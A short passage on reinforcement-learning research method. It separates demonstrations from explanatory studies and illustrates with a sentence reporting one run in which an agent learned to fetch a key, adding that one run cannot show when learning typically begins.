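Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from studies that try to explain how an algorithm behaves. A single compute-intensive run can be a good demonstration. The researchers could write, "In one run, the success rate rose from 10% to 60% between 2.9 and 3.1 million steps, and tests of the saved checkpoints show that the agent had learned to fetch the key." A reader with access to the checkpoints could verify both claims. The sentence doesn't say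 when the learning typically begins, because one run cannot show that.
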